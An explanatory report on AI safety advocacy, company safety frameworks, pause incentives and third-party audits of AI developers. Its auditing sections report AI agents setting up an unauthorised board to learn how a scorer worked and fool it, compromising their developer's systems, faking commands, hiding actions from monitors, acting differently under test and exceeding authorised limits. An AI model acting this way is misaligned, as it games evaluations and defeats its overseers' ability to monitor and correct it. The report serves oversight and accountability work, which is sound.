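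In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen estimated how cost-effective YouTube channels about AI safety are. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar = (minutes watched × audience weight × fidelity weight × alignment weight) ÷ cost

The audience weight is higher for viewers with more influence over AI. The fidelity weight reflects how much of the message gets across, and the alignment weight reflects how closely the message matches what the funder wants people to hear. All three weights are judgements, and an example with two invented channels shows how much they can change the result.

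| | Short explainers | Long interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Views | 10 million | 50,000 |
| Average time watched | 8 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Minutes watched per dollar | 400 | 40 |
| Audience × fidelity × alignment | 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 4 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 3.24 |
| Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar | 100 | 130 |

The interviews score higher, although the explainers get ten times as many minutes per dollar. If the funder lowers the interviews' audience weight from 4 to 3, their score falls to 97, below that of the explainers. A funder who wants a halt would also give a lower alignment weight to a channel that argues for a slower pace, so two funders can rank the same channels in opposite orders even if they agree on every view count.

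The formula can help rule out channels that do badly under any reasonable weights, but it's a poor way to choose between close competitors. It measures the average cost of past videos, not what the next dollar would buy, and minutes watched don't show whether viewers changed their minds. A funder could learn more by showing one video to randomly chosen people and questioning them a month later.

### Books, films, open letters, news and protest

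Books are well suited to helping people understand an argument, because readers spend hours with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues think that a message this stark gets attention but then triggers people's defences against thinking about death. This may be true of people who see only the title.

Films reach more people, but it is unclear how much the best-known precedent achieved. In November 1983, around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success, though polls at the time found little change in viewers' opinions. President Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him greatly depressed. A film may have more effect by influencing a few powerful viewers than by changing public opinion.

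Film-makers covering AI also have to decide whom to put on screen. Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, accuses a recent documentary of treating unequal views as equal by placing the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li next to Yudkowsky. The complaint is fair about Yudkowsky's credentials but weaker about the view he represents, which Hinton and Bengio largely share. Film-makers can avoid the argument by choosing speakers of similar standing.

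Open letters get most of their influence from who signs them. The 2023 statement was a single sentence that asked for no particular law, so hundreds of scientists could sign it alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This more specific request drew support from across politics, and its signatories included Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The three company heads, who were best placed to carry it out, did not sign.

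The search data suggest that the 2023 statement did little to mobilise the public, but ControlAI's advisers still use it to begin their briefings. An open letter is therefore worth writing if somebody plans to use it in meetings, and its wording matters for years afterwards. When researchers asked Americans why they disagreed with the statement, the most common reason was that other problems were more important, and many objected to its comparison of AI risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Only about 3% of responses described fears about AI as science fiction.

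News coverage costs campaigners almost nothing, but it usually depends on an event such as Coxon's resignation. Campaigners can't plan such an event, though they can have an accurate summary and an expert ready when one happens.

Protests about extinction remain small. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt frontier development, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, with about 300 people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts this with a petition in one Pennsylvania town that collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre, and takes the difference as evidence against the extinction message. But the townspeople were opposing a particular building that a local body could refuse, while PauseAI was asking for a halt that no one in London can grant alone.

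Small protests can still have an effect through the press. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports a randomised trial in which 2,573 British adults each read a real news article about a disruptive protest and 649 read none. Readers became more likely to mention the environment as an important issue. However, they answered straight after reading. They also already knew what climate campaigners want, and protesters who block a road for an unfamiliar cause may get less sympathy.

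Campaigners also tend to overstate what protest has achieved. A Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) says that activists rallied around the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams and forced cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, before the police arrested Williams in January 2020.

### How public campaigns fail

People may tire of warnings. Aventine's *AI Doomerism Has Gone Mainstream* suggests that an "IV drip of doom" could have the opposite of its intended effect. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI, but there is some support from the trial in which anger, but not anxiety, predicted action. A warning is less likely to leave people feeling helpless if it comes with something to do, such as writing a letter about a bill due for a vote.

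The partisan split that could lose a bill its Republican votes may not have reached the public yet. In Travis M.'s study, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. A campaign should therefore have Republican and independent spokespeople from the start, because recruiting them will be much harder once voters have taken sides, as Americans did over climate change.

Deadlines like Hinton's could add to what the journalist Kevin Roose has called a "crying wolf problem", in which people discount warnings because companies keep releasing AI systems and the world doesn't end. Most people who warn about AI never said those systems would end the world, but listeners don't keep track of exactly what was predicted. Fear of raising a false alarm can also silence experts. *Crying wolf*, a paper by Lucius Caviola and colleagues, finds that people hold back warnings to protect their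 reputations, especially when the risk is speculative and they would be the only one to speak. The paper proposes systems that let experts warn anonymously.

Giving a precise date is risky and adds little. In a survey described by ScienceBlog, Menon and Zhang found that telling people AI will arrive sooner did not make them feel more urgency. It is safer to say what a system did last month and which safeguard failed than to predict the year the world will end.

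Campaigns also face opponents with more money. The essay on extinction messages puts the industry's main political fund at $125 million, compared with the $20 million Anthropic gave to a group on the other side. Newton's account of the November elections suggests that such money had little effect there, but it could have more in a committee vote that gets little public attention.

Not all opposition is paid for. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* argues that exaggerated fear spreads because frightening stories attract bigger audiences than happy ones. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and teacher, objects to message testing itself. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not organisations that survey the public to find out what will turn it against AI. He thinks data centres do far less environmental harm than people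 believe, and warns that exaggerated fear of nuclear power led to millions of deaths from pollution by other fuels.

His objection is strong against a campaign that wants to stop superintelligence but talks about water use because that message scored well in a test. It is much weaker when campaigners test several honest explanations of the same danger to see which one people understand. A campaign can protect itself by publishing all the messages it tested, including those that failed, and by refusing to use any that its own staff would not defend to an expert.

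## Company safety commitments: how they work and whether they are kept

Campaigners can also press companies directly, as animal welfare groups did over eggs. Open Philanthropy funded campaigns that asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to use only cage-free eggs. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky recalls that ten protesters could be enough to get a promise. He thinks companies have kept about half of these promises, maybe more.

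He suggests a similar approach to AI, because interest groups fight over every line of a law, while a company may quickly accept a cheap measure to avoid bad publicity. But few people outside an AI company can see how it trains and tests a model, whereas anyone can look at the eggs in a shop.

### What Karnofsky asked companies to do

Cold Takes' *What AI companies can do today to help* is the part of Karnofsky's 2023 series written for the companies. He asked them to:

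- spend more on alignment research, and on protecting their models from theft, than profit alone would justify;
- help to write standards that say which abilities make a system dangerous and what a company must do when it observes them;
- avoid hype, including flashy demonstrations, because it attracts money and careless competitors;
- choose a legal structure, directors, investors and staff that would let the company give up profit to avoid a catastrophe;
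- decide beforehand when they would stop training stronger models, and whom they would tell.

He thought public commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future well enough to write good binding ones. Writing good binding commitments is difficult, but a company can drop a non-binding one as soon as keeping it would hurt its business.

Karnofsky also suggests asking, when a company says it did something for humanity, whether it could have justified the same decision as a way to sell more. Training a chatbot not to insult people is weak evidence of restraint, because customers want polite chatbots anyway.

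By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview in July 2025, he was working at Anthropic. In the interview, he argued that a company at the frontier can reduce risk in ways that others can't. It can develop safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy, such as filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help. It can also try out rules that regulators could later make compulsory, and gather data on what AI can do and how people use it.

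Karnofsky has a large conflict of interest. In 2023 he disclosed that his wife, Anthropic's president, owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This matters little for his list of proposals, which readers can judge for themselves, but more for his claim that Anthropic does more good by competing than harm by pushing others to race, because much of the evidence for that claim is internal to the company.

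### The parts of a safety framework

A safety framework, which California now requires large developers to publish, has five main parts. The table illustrates them with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as the company applied it to the hacking abilities of its model GPT-6 Astra. The entry on who decides comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies.

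| Part | What it settles | OpenAI's rule or practice for Astra | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Which ability counts as dangerous | Finding unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step | The wording is too loose to say whether a model has crossed it |
| Test | How the company would know | Its own evaluations, with assessments by outside experts | Testers miss abilities that users later find |
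| Required safeguard | What the company must then do | Stronger protection during development and before release | The company judges whether the protection is strong enough |
| Decision-maker | Who can refuse a release | A Safety Advisory Group, which leadership can override | The people who decide also want the release |
| Publication | What outsiders can check | A safety report, which the company updates | The company leaves out awkward results |

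The Future of Life Institute concludes that companies' safety frameworks have improved but sometimes lack measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. At Google DeepMind, for example, it is unclear who could halt a release against executives' wishes. xAI has no procedure that connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

A framework also needs to apply before release. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal test, so a rule that took effect only at launch would not have prevented it. The institute asks OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before staff use it widely.

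### GPT-6 Astra, from warning to release

On 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its then-unreleased model Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting when such capabilities could not be ruled out was a good rule. If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have spent weeks developing a dangerous model under ordinary security.

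Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and moved development into isolated environments with restricted network access. On the same day, Altman said the company wanted to make Astra generally available and needed a little longer, "but hopefully not too long" (Fiegerman 2026, *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards*).

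OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August and cited the Hugging Face breach and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. Fortune (2026) reports that the company stopped training new models for two weeks after the breach while it added monitoring of its agents and sealed its test environments more tightly.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the critical threshold, the first model to do so. OpenAI released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed.

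The release came with restrictions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI limited who could use the strongest hacking functions. It also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may have to review a flagged action, while a flagged task from a customer's own software stops. A company is unlikely to inconvenience paying customers this way just for appearances.

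OpenAI's (2026) safety report has a dated log of changes. It shows, for instance, that on 29 September the company added an appendix about always-on agents that run on Astra. Other companies should keep similar logs so that outsiders can see what a company knew, or at least said, on a given day.

The framework clearly changed how OpenAI developed and released Astra. There is less evidence that it could have stopped the release, which came 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. Its first framework, from December 2023, barred further development of any model that still scored "critical" with safeguards in place. A revision in April 2025 replaced that ban with a requirement for sufficient safeguards, which leaves more to the company's judgement.

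### Why a lone company is tempted to break its promise

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each promised to pause if their models become too dangerous. The invented numbers below show what each outcome is worth to each company, after accounting for its share of the danger.

| | B keeps its promise | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its promise** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
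| **A breaks it** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

If B pauses, A gets 10 by racing and 8 by pausing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 2 by pausing. A therefore gains 2 by breaking its promise whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 4 each, though each would get 8 if both paused.

A penalty removes the incentive to break the promise if the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds 2. With a penalty of 5, the chance of getting caught must exceed 40%, but with a penalty of 50 it only has to exceed 4%.

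Observation can help even without a penalty if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each company pauses until the other cheats, then races in every later round. A company that cheats gains 2 once, then loses 4 in each later round. Cheating then gains nothing on average if each round has at least a one in three chance of being followed by another. The arrangement fails if the companies cannot see what each other is doing, or if one round could settle the race for good, as some people expect when AI begins to design its own successors.

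Karnofsky disagrees. He told 80,000 Hours that many people in AI don't want to slow down together, because they don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. He expects that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would celebrate and recruit more easily.

Suppose B thinks the danger is overstated, so it values a joint pause at only 3 and a joint race at 6. A's threat to start racing again no longer worries B, because B prefers the race. B gains 7 by cheating while A pauses, so only an expected penalty above 7 would reliably deter it. If Karnofsky is right, companies can't solve the problem by agreeing among themselves, and laws matter more. He says he sees no way to reach a low level of risk unless government policy plays an important role.

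His account suits his employer, since it makes staying in the race look harmless. The leaders of the four biggest companies also endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, which fits the first table better than it fits his description. But the endorsement required no sacrifice, and it doesn't show how any of them would act if a rival paused first.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge and the later pauses

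Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. The version of its framework that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is what we would expect from the table, because a company loses less by pausing when it is well ahead. The change is also defensible. If B is going to race anyway, a pause by A may mainly give the lead to a less careful company. An honest conditional promise is also better than an unconditional one that nobody expects A to keep.

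However, if every company will pause only when it is safely ahead, at most one of them will ever pause. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned promises to pause alone, and that some companies made theirs depend on what competitors do. The institute's reviewers accused the companies of "moving goalposts". Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

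In a better conditional promise, a company would name the rivals that must also pause, say for how long, and explain how each company would check on the others. This would give competitors a reason to stop, unlike a promise to pause only when the company is well ahead.

Yet companies did pause later that year. After the two-week halt that followed the July breach, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic also postponed its next main training run.

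These decisions cost money, so they count against the simplest version of the table. The July breach probably helps explain them, because it raised both the chance of getting caught and the penalty, with journalists, state investigators and Congress all watching. A model that ignores its limits is also a bad product, and its maker might have to compensate the victims. By Karnofsky's test, a company that cared only about profit might have shelved the model too.

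The announced delays were also short, at two weeks for OpenAI's first pause and about two months for Anthropic's training run. They are good evidence that companies will accept a brief delay when a danger is visible and threatens them directly, but much weaker evidence about whether a company would stop for a year because of a danger mostly to other people.

### What the compliance studies measure

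In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House, including promises to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights. Nine more signed later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

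For the *AI Safety Index*, which has a broader aim, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 0 is an F.

| Company | White House promises, evidence to end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 76.7% | C (2.01) |
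| Microsoft | 73.3% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 66.7% | Not graded |
| Meta | 66.7% | D+ (1.32) |
| Apple | 13.3% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | Did not sign | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F (0.33) |

The 16 companies that signed the White House commitments scored 53% on average. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% matches the company scores they report. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

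These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that guards its model weights well but sensibly says little about how may score low. Scores can also overstate what a company does. The highest average, 92%, was for marking audio and images as made by AI, but half of the signatories didn't make systems that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

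The scores also don't show that the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they also do this to sell the models. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked the signatories whether they would keep their promises under a new president. Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

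The index's grades are lower partly because its reviewers judged whether a company's conduct was adequate given the danger, not whether the company had kept its commitments. Every company got its lowest or nearly its lowest grade on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very powerful systems under control. No company scored higher than D+ in this category, and the reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate".

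The grades are also opinions, and the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the seven disagreed. The institute campaigns for caution about AI, and at least two of the reviewers founded advocacy groups. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey. All three companies that got an F are among these four, so the grades may partly reflect whether a company answered the survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports Mistral's objection that the method doesn't suit companies whose models anyone can download.

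A funder or journalist can use the index to see which companies publish least. It is less useful for ranking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because their scores are close and predate the summer's breaches and pauses.

### What chemical plants and nuclear reactors add

Neither study compares companies that made a promise with similar ones that did not. Andrew King and Michael Lenox made that comparison for the American chemical industry in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

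In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety. At first nobody from outside inspected the members, and the association didn't punish those that fell short, so a company could join, enjoy the better reputation and change little. King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the figures on toxic emissions that federal law makes plants report. They found no evidence that members reduced pollution faster, and some evidence that they were slower.

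Later research by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that plants in the programme had far fewer accidents than they would otherwise have had, but released more toxic pollution than comparable plants. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. The AI pauses of 2026 fit this pattern, because they came when a model's behaviour threatened its own developer.

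The nuclear industry went further after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Roughly every two years, an INPO team that includes engineers from other operators spends about two weeks inspecting each plant. The team gives the plant a rating, and the heads of the operating companies see one another's results. A bad rating can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

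INPO also had a regulator behind it, and companies that ignored INPO knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close their plants. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that senior management was at fault, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

American reactors became more reliable, with a typical reactor going from about seven unplanned emergency shutdowns in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. But every operator belonged to INPO, and the commission tightened its own rules in the same years, so nobody can separate INPO's effect from that of the stricter rules. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that INPO worked.

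The most likely reason for the difference is that INPO's members had to admit expert inspectors, and the regulator and insurers could punish operators for what the inspectors found. Responsible Care began without expert inspections or penalties. In the payoff table's terms, the inspections raised the chance of getting caught, and the punishment was the penalty for being caught.

Another advantage for INPO was that most electricity companies in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so an operator lost no customers by teaching another to run a reactor safely. Operators also feared that one more accident anywhere would close every plant. An AI company, by contrast, may gain customers when a rival has problems, and it has secrets to protect from visiting engineers. Inspectors who work for no competitor would therefore suit AI better than INPO's peer teams.

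AI companies already face some legal penalties. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but its fines are at most $1 million each, which is very little for a company the size of Anthropic. The law may also encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, since vague promises are harder to break. The European Union's fines are a more serious threat because they can rise with a company's turnover.

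### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its single page asks each company for four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
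2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has faults corrected;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no legal force, sets no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and creates no certification system. The accord also doesn't name auditors or specify what they must test. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

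The accord also contains no capability threshold and no duty to stop, the part of a safety framework that would burden a company most. A company could follow all four layers and still release a model that its auditor considered dangerous.

Mondaq reasonably defends the accord on the grounds that detailed technical rules date quickly, while the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own controls is familiar from banking and other industries. The six signatories also accept in the accord that it may later make sense to turn its steps into law, so they will find it harder to call compulsory audits unworkable.

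Five days after the signing, Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force". According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

The companies and the administration met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. It should also announce by then how it will implement its controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

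The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies have to settle the standards. The schedule doesn't require a company to publish its auditor's findings, so the public may learn only that an audit took place. The accord should still produce reports that directors can't easily deny seeing and that a later investigation could demand.

### Asking for promises that outsiders can check

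Anyone who wants to influence the minimum standards has until the end of January. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, suited to each company's business, and publicly verifiable. They suggest, for example, that each company report on its progress six months after signing. The table applies this advice to three common promises.

| Vague promise | A version outsiders can check |
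|---|---|
| "We empower our safety team" | The head of safety can block a release, and the company announces within a week if anyone overrules that decision |
| "We protect our model weights" | An outside firm tries to steal the weights every year, and the company publishes whether it succeeded and when it fixed the flaws |
| "We will pause if the risk is too high" | The company stops training if a model does a named thing in a named test, and resumes only when an outside evaluator confirms the repair in writing |

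The promise about the safety team is probably the easiest to win, because it requires nothing of the company until a dispute arises. A yearly security test, in which people try to steal the company's most valuable property, costs money but also protects that property. A commitment to stop training will meet the most resistance, so campaigners should ask several companies for it at once and let each make its promise conditional on the others signing.

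The egg campaigners held more protests against companies that had not kept their word. An AI campaign likewise needs a budget for the years after companies sign, so that someone can check each deadline and publish the names of companies that miss it.

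## Outside checks on AI companies: auditors, employees, investors and insurers

Anyone can check whether an AI company published a report on time, but checking whether it stopped a training run or repaired a faulty monitor requires access to the company or information from people who work there. Auditors, employees, investors and insurers can do some of this checking.

| Group | What it can see | What it can do | Who pays it | How it fails |
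|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Whatever the agreement covers | Test claims and publish findings | Donors, the company or a public pool | The company picks them and narrows the questions |
| Employees | Daily work, often only their own team's | Object, refuse, report, resign | The company, partly in shares | They fear for their pay, or leave and lose their view |
| Investors | Published accounts, and more in private funding rounds | Set terms, vote, sue, sell | Their clients | Founders outvote them, and speed may pay better |
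| Insurers | Application forms and past claims | Raise prices, set conditions, refuse cover | The company they insure | The policy covers a tiny part of a catastrophe |

### The steps of an audit

A third-party audit is an examination of a company's systems and claims by a body the company does not control. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

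In Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the proposed remedy is to check a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo has since agreed to do this at OpenAI, on terms that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out. An audit of this kind has seven steps:

1. The company makes a claim that could turn out to be false. One of OpenAI's is that its models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.
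2. Both sides agree in writing on the questions, the access and the right to publish.
3. The auditors decide what evidence would refute the claim and ask for it. Apollo will get selected models, training data and records of behaviour that monitors flagged.
4. The auditors run their own tests.
5. The company reads a draft, points out errors and requests redactions.
6. The auditors publish their methods and conclusions, and list the questions they couldn't assess.
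7. Somebody returns to check that the company has fixed the faults.

In a trial at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, the safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The public got a broad summary of the 61 pages that OpenAI received.

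### Six days inside OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows more fully what outsiders can learn. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them around 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board the agents had set up. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth.

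About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas Hugging Face's investigators had believed they wanted the solutions to the test. Many had impossible tasks, and they had already worked out how to generate the right answers. But they thought the scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating, a check that OpenAI hadn't set up. Locking away the solutions would therefore have left the agents' main motive in place.

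The agreement covered seven questions and a period that OpenAI chose. It excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. Agents had used similar boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough inquiry needs the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, staff interviews and searches of the training data. In this case, it got the interviews and most of the transcripts.

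For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the team pointed out the gaps in a draft report, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. Auditors should therefore list what is missing while the company can still provide it.

No human could read so much in six days, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The team could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 transcripts also contained commands that agents had faked, though all the fakes the team found were small tests.

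An auditor that charges nothing can still depend on companies inviting it back. METR says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its conclusions.

### What made pollution auditors more truthful

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who send pollution readings to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years. They took 473 factories and randomly gave about half of them four changes:

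- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, where other factories paid 24,000 on average, too little to cover proper measurements;
- independent engineers repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random, without warning;
- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

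Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory met a pollution limit. The changes cut the chance of a false report by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better firms alone don't explain the improvement. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, cut the most.

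The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, lenient auditors get more work. Without surprise checks, a factory can secretly pay its auditor for a good report. The rarer the checks, the heavier the penalty has to be. The same applies to the penalty for a company that breaks a promise to pause.

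Someone other than the AI company should choose its auditor and pay a fee that covers the work whatever the audit finds. A second team should repeat part of the work without notice, and accurate auditors should earn more. An authority should be able to act on what auditors report.

Surprise checks are the hardest part to copy. Two engineers can sample the same chimney, but evaluators have no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. For this reason, Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" assumes more than the science can yet support. Repeat checks would work better today on plain facts, such as whether a monitor covered every internal use of a model. Having two teams publish separate judgements would help more in assessing how dangerous a model is.

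### Embedded evaluators, and the rule applied to them

Altman said in September that OpenAI would match Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly an employee's access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced the first such team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may dispute a redaction in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

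OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other organisations on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, while METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues, correctly on the published terms, that access to selected material falls short of Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

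An earlier arrangement gave METR such access at Anthropic and led to two reports, published on the same day. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The main finding of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning.

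| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can act on a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | The pollution regulator |
| METR's inquiry at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, apart from free use of models | OpenAI |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, under its usual policy | Anthropic |
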